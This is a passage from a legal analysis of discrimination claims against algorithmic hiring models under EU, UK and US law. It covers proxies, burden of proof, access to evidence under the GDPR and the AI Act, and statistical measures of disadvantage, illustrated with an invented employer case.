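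In the United States, disparate treatment requires intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by a protected characteristic. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving the characteristic out of the model, unless someone chose the other features to harm a group. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call choosing features for that purpose "masking". For example, an employer might use postal codes to hide that it is rejecting applicants from an ethnic group. They think accidental proxy discrimination is probably more common.

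A very close proxy can still be evidence of intent. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court observed that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) applies this reasoning to statistical models. Suppose a university rejects applicants with a foreign accent, and accent matches national origin 95% of the time. The closer the match, the harder it is to believe that the university did not notice, especially if it continues after being told. But a disparity alone does not prove intent. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a zoning rule that restricted affordable housing, because the challengers had not shown a discriminatory purpose.

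In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the case in Fagan's title, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in university admissions and warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Universities may still consider neutral factors that correlate with race, such as family income. Fagan points out that courts have no clear test for when such a factor has become a substitute for race, and proposes limits for admissions, lending and employment.

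One proposal is to prohibit perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for a protected trait when other variables would serve the same purpose. Fagan imagines a university where 20% of applicants come from schools so segregated that the school's name reveals their race. If grades and test scores predict academic success equally well, the school's name adds only information about race. Fagan argues that the university could face a claim of intentional discrimination if it knows this and still uses the name.

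For weaker substitutes, Fagan would compare models and require the one with the least "proxy power", a measure that combines how closely the variables correlate with a characteristic and how much they contribute to the prediction. Suppose an employer plans to hire 100 people. A model that considers degree subject selects 60 men and 40 women, while a model without it selects 50 of each. Both groups are expected to add $20 million in profit, so the employer should leave out degree subject. This proposal works much like existing disparate impact law, and Fagan would still require claimants to find the better model, provided they have access to data for testing.

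Fagan also suggests capping proxy power, so that courts need not compare nearly identical models. In Fagan's illustration, an analyst adds race to a model and measures how much more of the variation in the outcome the model then explains. An increase of 5 percentage points or less might be acceptable.

This way of measuring proxy power would pass the worst possible proxy, because adding race to a model that already contains a perfect substitute for it will not improve the model's predictions. In Fagan's own example, a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which work only because they reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status makes both variables redundant, but the model explains no more than before. A cap would need a measure of what the existing variables reveal about protected traits and how the model uses that information.

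### Choosing a claim

In the invented case, the women's best claim depends on what they can show about the model. The table lists four possibilities, all with invented facts.

| What the women can show | Example | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer chose a proxy in order to reject women | An email asks for extra weight on a hobby because few women list it | Direct discrimination | Disparate treatment |
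| Everyone harmed by the proxy is a woman | The model marks down the 40 women with both school features | Direct discrimination, if the effect on their scores was significant | Disparate impact; disparate treatment if there is also evidence of intent |
| Nearly everyone harmed by the proxy is a woman | The word "women's" lowers the scores of 125 applicants, 120 of them women | Direct discrimination is arguable in the EU; indirect is safer in the UK | Disparate impact |
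| The proxy harms women more often than men | Hobbies and phrasing lower the scores of 3,000 applicants, 2,400 of them women | Indirect discrimination; direct is arguable if the model copied the managers' bias | Disparate impact |

The women are unlikely to know which row applies when they bring their claim, because the employer holds the model and the training file. In Europe, they would do well to allege direct discrimination and, in case that fails, indirect discrimination. The direct claim may help only some of them, because the school proxy affects 40 of the 4,000 women who applied. A woman who attended a different school could not rely on it and would need evidence of another exact proxy or evidence that the model copied the managers' bias. Otherwise, she would have to bring an indirect claim and face the employer's justification.

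## Getting the evidence and placing the burden of proof

When the invented employer's model rejects a woman, she receives a standard email that contains none of the information she needs to bring a claim. To claim indirect discrimination, she needs to know that a model rejected her, and she needs the other applicants' results broken down by sex. To claim direct discrimination through a proxy, she also needs access to the model or its training file, because she has to show which features lowered her score.

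An applicant who suspects that software was involved may still not know which program to blame. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, note that one program may take in the applications, another read the résumés and a third score them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case against a supplier of hiring software, the plaintiff had only the pattern of his rejections to rely on. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time, often outside business hours and once in less than an hour.

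### Kim and Eisler's argument about information

Kim and Eisler argue that US disparate impact law works better for decisions made by algorithms than for those made by people, though many scholars think it cannot cope with algorithms. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood or the time of day, so a pattern in the manager's decisions is hard to attribute to any one cause. A model applies the same criteria to everyone, and anyone with access can rerun it on the same applications and compare the results by group, without understanding how it works inside. Kim and Eisler consider the law sound but "starved of information", and argue that successful lawsuits are rare because most victims never discover the discrimination.

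This explanation is hard to confirm, because nobody can count the claims that people never brought, and cost or doubts about the law may also have deterred people from bringing them. But mortgage lending offers some support, because US lenders have to report data on their loans. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes how the federal credit union regulator used reports from 2020 and 2021 to study racial disparities. Mortgage applicants then cited that research in a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union.

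Kim and Eisler's most novel proposal is to send synthetic applications to hiring models. Civil rights groups have long used testers, people who apply for a home or a job just to see how the landlord or employer treats them. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available housing could sue under the Fair Housing Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that researchers who audit websites with fictitious profiles do not violate the federal computer fraud statute merely by breaking the sites' terms of service.

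Synthetic applications may miss learned proxies. An and colleagues' experiment isolated the effect of the name. If an employer removed names before scoring, a test of that kind would find nothing, even if the model gave lower scores for hobbies that women list more often. Testers would need real applications to learn how hobbies, schools and phrasing differ between men and women, so that they could vary them in the same way. For models that score games, such as those of pymetrics, they would also need people to play the games.

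Kim and Eisler also want employers, lenders and landlords to report the outcomes of algorithmic decisions by protected group. They base this proposal on the EEO-1 report, in which US employers count their staff by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. That report leaves out the people an employer turned away, so it would not reveal the invented model's effect. Their third proposal would give regulators a right to demand aggregate results, but not source code or trade secrets. They note that neither California's risk assessments nor the EU's fundamental rights impact assessments require organisations to routinely file outcomes by group.

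An audit right would depend on a regulator willing to use it, and Kim and Eisler report that the Trump administration has indicated it will no longer pursue disparate impact claims. Compulsory reports and audits would also need new legislation or regulations. Kim and Eisler's claim that existing law is adequate is therefore best read as applying to the definition of discrimination, not to disclosure rules.

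### How European law shifts the burden of proof

The EU's equality directives can help a claimant who lacks information by shifting the burden of proof. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The EU adopted this rule for sex discrimination in 1997, and its later directives use almost identical wording. Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act has a similar effect.

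The Court of Justice had already shifted the burden in 1989, in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, usually called *Danfoss*. The Danish company Danfoss added individual supplements to basic wages, based partly on mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average than women. It could not show why, because no woman could tell why her pay differed from that of a man doing the same work.

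The court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", a woman need only show that women earn less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its practice is not discriminatory. Requiring more would leave her without effective legal protection, because she has no way to find out more.

Danfoss could still justify rewarding mobility, meaning adaptability to different hours and workplaces, by showing that it mattered for the employee's specific tasks. The same applied to training, and seniority needed no special justification. But if "mobility" meant the quality of a person's work and women systematically scored lower on it, the employer had no defence, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work should be generally less good.

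Rejected job applicants usually have no averages to present as evidence. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the claimant was a Russian-born engineer, then around 50, whose degree Germany recognised. She applied twice to Speech Design for a post as an experienced software developer, and the company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the German courts to make the company produce the successful candidate's file.

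The Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave her no right to the file, but that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts from which a court presumes direct or indirect discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had not interviewed her after either advertisement. It had to look at all the circumstances, so an employer's silence isn't enough by itself to win the case. The ruling still gives the women in the invented case a reason to ask the employer for its pass rates in writing, even if they expect it to refuse.

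### Whether an unexplained model resembles Danfoss's pay system

The rejected women are in much the same position as the women at Danfoss, since they cannot tell what lowered their scores. *Danfoss* concerned pay, but the court relied on an earlier ruling against an opaque recruitment system, so its reasoning should extend to hiring.

Under the court's reasoning, the employer shouldn't be able to show that its system is not "totally lacking in transparency" just by publishing a list of the model's inputs. That reasoning depended on whether an employee could find out why she earned less. A woman cannot learn from a list that includes hobbies and schools whether hers counted against her, or in what combination.

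The employer has a better reply, which is that the Danfoss figures compared men and women in the same wage groups, whereas job applicants may differ widely in their qualifications. A lower pass rate for women could therefore reflect differences in who applied. The women's case would be stronger if they could compare applicants with similar experience, but the employer also holds the records they would need to do this.

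*Danfoss* therefore helps only once someone has obtained results by sex. After that, a model the employer cannot explain could count against it. Danfoss's managers presumably knew why they had awarded each supplement, but an employer that bought or trained a complex model may not know why the model rejected anyone. Kim and Eisler make a similar point about the United States, where a company that cannot interpret its model will struggle to show that the model is job-related. The employer could still defend itself without explaining individual decisions, for instance by showing that equally qualified men and women pass at the same rate.

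### Discovery in the United States

An American claimant has to prove that the practice causes the disparate impact, but has a stronger right to the evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and data from the other, the women could ask for every applicant's score and result. Their complaint must normally survive a motion to dismiss first, so they need some evidence before they can demand the rest. In 2024, the judge in *Mobley* allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed.

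Companies often object that a model is a trade secret. Kim and Eisler consider this a secondary problem, which is plausible early in an indirect discrimination claim. The women can show a disadvantage from the results alone, and a judge can allow only lawyers and experts to see sensitive material. The objection matters more if the women need the model itself to establish what it uses as a proxy or to look for a less discriminatory version.

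The shortage of information can persist after a case begins. Chien and colleagues examined 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination, including private lawsuits, complaints to regulators and government cases. They found that companies often give incomplete or inconsistent information, because they documented their systems poorly or because they strategically withhold it. Investigators may have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. If the invented employer scored the women in January and retrained the model in March, a test of the current version might reveal little about why the employer rejected them.

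### Explanations under data protection law

In the EU, the women can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing insufficient.

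According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If one of the women learned from such an explanation that she would have passed without the word "women's" in her application, she would have a clue to a possible proxy.

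A company cannot refuse to disclose information just by claiming that it is a trade secret. The authority or court examines the disputed information in private and weighs both sides' interests. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws that automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure are due for revision.

The right covers automated decisions, so an employer may argue that a recruiter made the final choice. The court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling weakens this argument. As Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A supplier's hiring score could qualify if recruiters nearly always follow it.

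Article 15 gives each person an explanation of her own case only. Suppose 200 rejected women each ask for one, and 150 learn that a career break lowered their scores. They would not learn how many men had a career break or what share of each sex passed. The explanations could still help persuade a court to presume discrimination, especially if the employer refused to supply the missing figures. The EU may yet change these rights. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

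### What the AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act classifies systems used in employment as high-risk and imposes duties on their developers and deployers. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

| Provision of the AI Act | What it could give a claimant | When it applies |
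|---|---|---|
| Article 4a | Bias tests using sensitive data, which it permits but does not require from most organisations | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 77 | Help from an equality body, which can obtain documents that exist under the Act | Since 2 August 2026, though developers need not yet produce most of the documents |
| Article 86 | An explanation of the model's role in a decision | Since 2 August 2026 on paper, but in doubt for now |
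| Articles 10, 11, 13 and 26 | Checks of training data for bias, technical documentation, instructions for deployers, and notice to applicants that a high-risk system is in use | From 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 is in doubt because the amendment postponed the rules it relies on but not the article itself. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for the main elements of the decision and the role of the high-risk system in it. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification of high-risk systems among the postponed rules. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring model is legally high-risk yet. The employer would also lack the developer's instructions, which are meant to provide the information it needs to explain a decision.

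These duties may not cover some models even after December 2027. If a high-risk system is already in service by then, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the employer in the example is a private company that keeps its present model, the women may never get an explanation under Article 86. If it retrains the model on new data, their right to one could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design.

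### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

Even complete results cannot show whether a group is disadvantaged if nobody knows which applicants belong to it. An employer can ask, but many applicants won't answer. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had not stated their race. Those who do answer may also differ from those who don't. US law forbids creditors to consider protected characteristics in lending, which discourages them from collecting the data. Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled a class action over allegedly discriminatory insurance premiums, nobody could notify the prospective class members.

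Investigators often estimate race from names and addresses instead. Chien and colleagues describe the common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines a person's surname and location with census data. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans live in the person's neighbourhood, compared with 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each pair gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

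Errors in these estimates can hide much of a disadvantage. Suppose another employer has 1,000 Black applicants and 9,000 white applicants, and its model passes 30% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants. An analyst's method labels 80% of the Black applicants and 5% of the white applicants as Black. If the errors are unrelated to who passes, the group labelled Black contains 800 Black and 450 white applicants, and 37% of them pass. The rate for everyone else is just under 50%, so the analyst measures a gap of about 12 points when the true gap is 20.

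The method's errors may also be related to whether applicants pass. It is likely to miss Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and if they pass more often than other Black applicants, leaving them out makes the gap look larger. Chien and colleagues want better ways to include this uncertainty in the final estimate of disparate impact. The women in the invented case have less of a problem because first names are a fairly good guide to sex, but nobody can reliably infer a disability from a name and address.

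The GDPR has given European employers another reason not to collect such data. It restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The hypothetical employer could always have compared its results for men and women, but would have needed a specific legal basis to do the same for ethnicity. The original AI Act provided that basis only for developers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026, Article 4a has extended it to deployers and to the developers of other systems.

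An organisation may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document who has access, and record why it needed them. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

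These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they could leave a claimant without evidence. An employer might test its model, find that it disadvantages an ethnic minority, correct it and delete the data before anyone sues over the earlier rejections. A claimant's expert could not then repeat the test. The employer could still keep a table of pass rates by group, which would normally contain no personal data, so a claimant should ask for the test report as well as the underlying records.

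Article 4a also expressly states that deployers have no obligation to look for bias, and an employer may prefer not to test its model in case the results become evidence against it. But in Europe, if the claimants establish enough facts to shift the burden of proof, an employer that never tested its model may have no evidence to rebut the presumption of discrimination.

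## Naming the challenged practice and showing the disadvantage

Suppose the employer hands over its results by sex. The model passed 1,800 of the 6,000 men (30%) and 840 of the 4,000 women (21%). To use these figures to claim indirect discrimination, the women must name the challenged practice, which is the rule, criterion or process they say caused the difference.

The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores at least 70 goes through to a recruiter. The women could challenge a single feature (such as the word "women's"), the scores, the cut-off of 70, or the model as a whole.

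Challenging only one feature is risky. In the earlier calculation, a vote of 101 weak features produced a gap of 18 points between men and women. Removing any one of them would hardly change the gap, because the other 100 would still reveal almost every applicant's sex. An employer could repeat this test for each feature and truthfully show that no single one matters much.

The cut-off is easier to isolate, and someone at the company presumably chose it. The table shows the effect of other cut-offs, assuming that men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread and that women's average score is lower by just enough to produce the actual pass rates.

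| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter | 5% | 2.7% | 2.3 points | 0.54 |
| The employer's | 30% | 21% | 9 points | 0.70 |
| Much more lenient | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.85 |

A stricter cut-off narrows the percentage-point gap in pass rates but makes a woman's chance of passing much lower relative to a man's. Any cut-off disadvantages women only because their scores are lower, so if they challenged the cut-off alone, the employer could blame the scores. They would do better to challenge the requirement to score at least 70 on this model, which covers both the scoring and the cut-off.

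### Wards Cove and the exception for inseparable elements

American law has the strictest rule on naming the challenged practice. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned two companies that ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. A group of nonwhite cannery workers blamed this on several practices, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring former staff, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria.

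The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the workers could not rely on racial imbalance "at the bottom line" alone and had to show that each practice they attacked had a significantly disparate impact. Justice White, who wrote the opinion, expected complaints that this was too burdensome. He answered that claimants have broad access to employers' records in discovery, and that federal guidelines require many employers to record how their selection procedures affect different groups.

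Congress overturned parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991 but kept the requirement that claimants identify the practice they are challenging. In section 703(k) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, it also added an exception that lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. Under another provision, employers need not justify a specific practice if they prove that it does not cause the disparity.

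Swisher argues that the requirement to name the challenged practice defeats many claims against models. If a model relies on 100 features, and only some correlate with race, the disparity may come from how the features interact rather than from any single one. Swisher considers it unrealistic to expect a claimant to find one feature that caused it.

The 1991 exception seems to fit this problem, but the claimant has to prove that it applies. An employer's expert could argue that a model is easy to take apart, since anyone with access can delete a feature, rerun the model and measure the change. The women's expert could reply that the result depends on which other features remain. Deleting one of the 101 features barely changes the gap, but deleting all of them closes it, so testing the features one at a time does not identify the cause.

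### Whether the model is itself the practice

Kim and Eisler would avoid this argument, because they regard the model as the particular practice that Title VII requires a claimant to identify. They call an algorithm "flat", meaning that, unlike a manager's judgement, it is one fixed process with one set of inputs and weights.

Models have been contrasted with the discretion at issue in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), a case about decisions that the company left to individual managers. Current and former female employees wanted to sue together on behalf of some 1.5 million employees. According to *Finds Wal-Mart Workers’ Claims Lack “Commonality”*, a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Supreme Court found no "specific employment practice" that tied the claims together, only delegated discretion. FordHarrison, another law firm, reports that the Court also considered an overall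 disparity between men and women insufficient to show that this discretion had a disparate impact.

Claimants can still challenge human judgement after *Dukes*, as Kim and Eisler accept in a footnote. To sue as a class, the women needed to show a common way of exercising discretion, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that they had not. The Court had already decided in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that claimants could challenge subjective decisions for disparate impact. Otherwise, an employer could protect a discriminatory test by adding a brief interview and declaring that the test was not decisive. For the same reason, the invented employer cannot protect its model merely by having a recruiter make the final choice.

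On the main point, Kim and Eisler have a better argument than Swisher, at least when a single model makes the decision. Every applicant then faces the same model, whereas Wal-Mart's managers each made their own decisions. A federal court has already described Workday's screening system as a "unified policy". Older cases about tests also support Kim and Eisler. The workers in *Griggs* challenged the Wonderlic test as a whole and did not have to say which questions Black candidates found harder. A model's features are much like a test's questions. Swisher's solution, a new statutory test for proxies, would also examine the whole system's output rather than single features.

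Their argument is less secure when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices, because causation is then harder to analyse, as Paetzold and Willborn explain in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*. Suppose an application form rejects anyone with a gap in employment, including the same 300 women the model would reject. Dropping only the form or only the model would not help them, so the employer could say of each that it makes no difference. The women could ask the court to treat the two as one process, but the employer could argue that the stages are separable, which would be easier if it had recorded the result of each.

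Language models raise a different difficulty, because they may give the same résumé a different score each time. Kim and Eisler reply that these scores come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many applicants is stable. That is true only while the model and its instructions stay the same. If every recruiter writes their own instructions, the practice is closer to the discretion left to individual managers in *Dukes*, even though one model produces all the scores.

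### Claimants need not explain the disadvantage

British claimants have a further advantage from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment for promotion to certain grades. In 2010, a firm of occupational psychologists reported that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. The likelihood of either result arising by chance was 0.1%.

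Nobody knew why these groups did worse. The Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to prove the reason, and that each of them had failed for that same reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, pointed out that no definition of indirect discrimination in UK or EU law had ever required an explanation of the disadvantage. She wrote that a requirement to hold a high chess grade would put women at a disadvantage, although there is no generally accepted explanation for their lower average grades.

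Claimants must prove that the practice caused the disadvantage, both to the group and to themselves. The reason the practice has this effect may be genetic, social or another of the employer's rules, and it need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. The women in the invented case therefore don't have to find out which hobbies or phrases the model picked up. If they show that the requirement to score 70 causes more women than men to fail, a learned proxy is no harder to challenge at this stage than a height requirement.

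The Home Office also worried about undeserving claimants, who had failed for reasons unrelated to the group's disadvantage. Lady Hale answered that an employer may show that the test did not harm a particular person, for instance if he arrived late or did not finish. The hypothetical employer could make this argument about a woman who submitted a half-empty form. It would find the argument harder to make about a woman who completed the form and scored 62, unless it could explain her score.

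*Essop* does not bind courts in EU countries, though Lady Hale relied on the wording of the EU directives as well as the UK Act. Under *Essop*, the employer can still justify the practice. Lady Hale saw "no shame" in having to justify one, and noticed a reluctance in the cases to reach the question of justification.

### Measuring the gap

In the United States, the usual starting point is the selection ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group. The women's ratio here is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below that threshold as evidence of adverse impact, the regulations' term for this kind of disparity.

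The four-fifths rule is a guideline for agencies, not part of Title VII. Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and they complain that machine-learning researchers give it far too much weight and often misrepresent the law as a result. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact when a selection tool uses AI. The agency has since proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule, though Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that this would not repeal Title VII.

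One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The model rejected 79% of women and 70% of men, so the employer could correctly say that women are 13% more likely to fail (79 ÷ 70 = 1.13). The women could also correctly say that they are 30% less likely to pass, since 21% of women passed compared with 30% of men (21 ÷ 30 = 0.70). The four-fifths rule uses pass rates, which makes gaps look larger when few people pass.

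The ratio also takes no account of the number of applicants, so it cannot rule out chance. A significance test does this by comparing the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if men and women had the same underlying pass rate. The best estimate of that common rate is the rate for everyone, p = 2,640 ÷ 10,000 = 0.264. The calculation is then:

Standard error = √[p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ number of men + 1 ÷ number of women)]

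= √[0.264 × 0.736 × (1 ÷ 6,000 + 1 ÷ 4,000)] = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

The actual gap of 9 points is 10 standard errors. American courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as too large to attribute to chance, a guide the Supreme Court gave in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection. If 60 men and 40 women had applied, with the same pass rates, the standard error would be 9 points and the gap would be only one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

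| Applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Selection ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | 10 |
| 100 | 30% | 21% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 27% | 0.90 | 3.2 |

In the second row, the four-fifths rule signals a problem that may not exist. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that such false alarms are common even when the underlying groups do not differ. If 60 men and 40 women each had a 26.4% chance of passing, the women's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of the men's about a quarter of the time.

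In the third row, the ratio is well above 0.8, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the regulations, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Practical significance matters because, with enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With a million applicants, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would exceed two standard errors, and an employer could fairly question whether a court should care. In the third row, by contrast, 120 more women would have passed at the men's rate.

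### What counts as a particular disadvantage

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and its wording has become looser, as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Essop*. Under the UK's Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, a claimant had to show that the proportion of women who could comply with a condition was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. An EU directive of 1997 referred to a practice that disadvantages "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. Since 2000, the directives have covered a practice that "would put" a group "at a particular disadvantage". A claimant may use statistics to prove this but does not have to.

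In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in Roma districts, the Court of Justice explained that a "particular disadvantage" is one that particularly affects people of a given ethnic origin, and that it need not be serious or obvious. This flexibility helps claimants who have no statistics, but it also makes cases hard to predict and gives developers no numerical threshold for checking a model before release.

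Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a statistical starting point for European judges in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They compare a group's share of the people who lost out with its share of the people who succeeded. In the invented case, women are 40% of the applicants, and the shares are:

Women's share of those rejected = 3,160 ÷ 7,360 = 43%

Women's share of those passed = 840 ÷ 2,640 = 32%

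Women make up a larger share of the rejected applicants than of the successful ones, a demographic disparity of 11 percentage points. Such a disparity exists whenever women's pass rate is lower than men's, so the comparison presents the same gap in a different form. The proposal's second step, conditional demographic disparity, adds to this by repeating the comparison among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as having applied for the same job. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do not set a threshold because they want judges to keep deciding how much inequality is too much and which similarities are relevant.

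### Choosing the pool and the stage

To show a disadvantage, a comparison must use the right pool of people. The workers in *Wards Cove* compared the largely nonwhite canning lines with the largely white workforce in the better jobs. The Supreme Court thought the canning lines were the wrong pool because most of those workers had not applied for the better jobs and many qualified people worked elsewhere. The companies also recruited for the canning lines through a mostly nonwhite union. If they had stopped doing so, the disparity might have vanished without any change in how they filled the better jobs.

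The Court preferred to compare the people selected with the qualified applicants, as long as nothing had deterred qualified nonwhite people from applying. If the invented employer's advertisements had put many women off, the 4,000 who applied might be unusually determined and well qualified, and their pass rate would then understate the disadvantage to women as a whole.

A gap can also disappear from the overall figures if a pool mixes several jobs. A different employer might have 900 male and 900 female applicants for two jobs. For one job, 150 of 300 men (50%) and 240 of 600 women (40%) pass. For the other, 120 of 600 men (20%) and 30 of 300 women (10%) pass. Women pass at a lower rate for both jobs, yet 270 men and 270 women pass overall, because more of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. The pymetrics records showed a milder version of this, with lower ratios for Black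 applicants at some positions than overall.

Combining groups of people can have the same effect. The analysts in *Essop* had a more detailed breakdown but put all non-white candidates into one group to make their figures more reliable. The employment tribunal left open whether this grouping was appropriate. In An and colleagues' experiment, comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would have hidden most of the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for Black women and Black men.

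The women must also choose the stage at which to measure the disadvantage. Suppose the recruiter sees the 1,800 men and 840 women who passed, and hires 180 men and 120 women. The employer has then hired 3% of the men who applied and 3% of the women, so there is no gap in the final hiring rates. But the model still turned away women at a higher rate than men, and hiring 120 other women does not help those it turned away.

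*Wards Cove* confirms that an employer cannot escape liability just by showing that its final workforce is balanced. It cites *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which Black employees of a state agency had to pass a written examination to be considered for permanent promotion. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, which was about 68% of the white candidates' pass rate. The employees could challenge the examination whatever happened at later stages. The women should therefore ask for the model's own results as well as the number of people hired.

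### Controls that hide the disadvantage

Employers often respond to a raw gap by controlling for another factor, which means comparing only people who are alike on that factor. Suppose the 10,000 applicants fall into the following two groups.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Pass rate for both sexes | Women's share of those passed | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
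| Group A | 1,440 of 3,600 | 384 of 960 | 40% | 21% | 21% |
| Group B | 360 of 2,400 | 456 of 3,040 | 15% | 56% | 56% |

The totals are the same as before, but men and women now pass at the same rate within each group. Women therefore make up the same share of the successes as of the rejections in each group, so the conditional demographic disparity is zero.

Whether this clears the employer depends on what separates the groups. If they applied for different jobs and job A had more places, controlling for group is sensible, because the model treated men and women alike for each job and women mostly applied for the one with fewer places. But if group A is people who have never taken a career break and group B is people who have, the career break is acting as a proxy for sex. The figures the employer offers as proof that the model does not disadvantage women would then show how it does.

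The UK Supreme Court considered a real example of such a control in *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided together with *Essop*. Mr Naeem was an imam employed as a prison chaplain. The Prison Service raised chaplains' pay with length of service. Before 2002, it had not given Muslim chaplains salaried posts because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners. In 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Muslim chaplain and a Christian chaplain with the same salaried start date and appraisal record earned the same.

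The Employment Appeal Tribunal therefore left out everyone employed before 2002 and found no disadvantage. The Supreme Court held that they belonged in the pool because the pay scheme applied to all the chaplains, and that the effect of length of service was for the employer to justify. Lady Hale quoted an earlier judge's principle that the pool should not have the disputed condition built into it. Mr Naeem still lost, because the original tribunal had accepted the employer's justification and the Court would not disturb that finding.

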